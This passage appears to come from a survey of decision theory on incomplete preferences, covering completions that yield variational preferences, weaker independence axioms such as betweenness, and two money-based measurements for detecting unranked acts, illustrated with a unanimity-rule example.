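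No transitive order can contain this cycle and keep its strict preferences, so Faro weakens Consistency. The complete order has to follow the incomplete one only when the incomplete order ranks an act at least as high as a constant act. If the complete order is also a monotone and continuous preorder that satisfies Default to Certainty, it is a variational preference with the same utility and with the allowances as its penalties.

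In the numerical example, the completion is V, which does not contain the incomplete order. The incomplete order ranks (1, 0) at least as high as (0.7, 0.2), but V assigns 0.3 to the first and 0.4 to the second. The two orders still share u because they agree on constant acts, and the lemma on containment concerns only those acts.

### Weaker independence among lotteries

Some models also weaken independence when the probabilities are known. According to Chambers and colleagues, Maccheroni combined incomplete preferences with a form of independence restricted to prospects that rise and fall together. One prospect is then better than another if it has a higher value under every function in a set of functions that transform the probabilities. Safra replaced independence with betweenness, under which a mixture of two lotteries ranks between them. In such models, the value of a mixture need not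 be the average of the values of its parts, so a completion may have no affine utility to share.

An experimenter can look for incompleteness without deciding which form of independence is right. Chambers and colleagues propose two measurements for a pair of acts f and g with money payoffs. The first is the largest sure amount one can subtract from f such that the result is at least as good as g. The second is the largest sure amount one can add to f such that g is at least as good as the result. Either amount can be negative. If the order is transitive, continuous and strictly monotone, the acts are unranked exactly when both amounts are negative.

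Under the unanimity rule with probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7 and utility equal to money, let f be the bet (1, 0) and g a sure 0.4. The first amount is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, and the second is 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3. The person will therefore rank the bet at least as high as the sure 0.4 only if it pays at least 0.1 more, and at most as high only if it pays at least 0.3 less. For a complete order, the two amounts always add up to zero.
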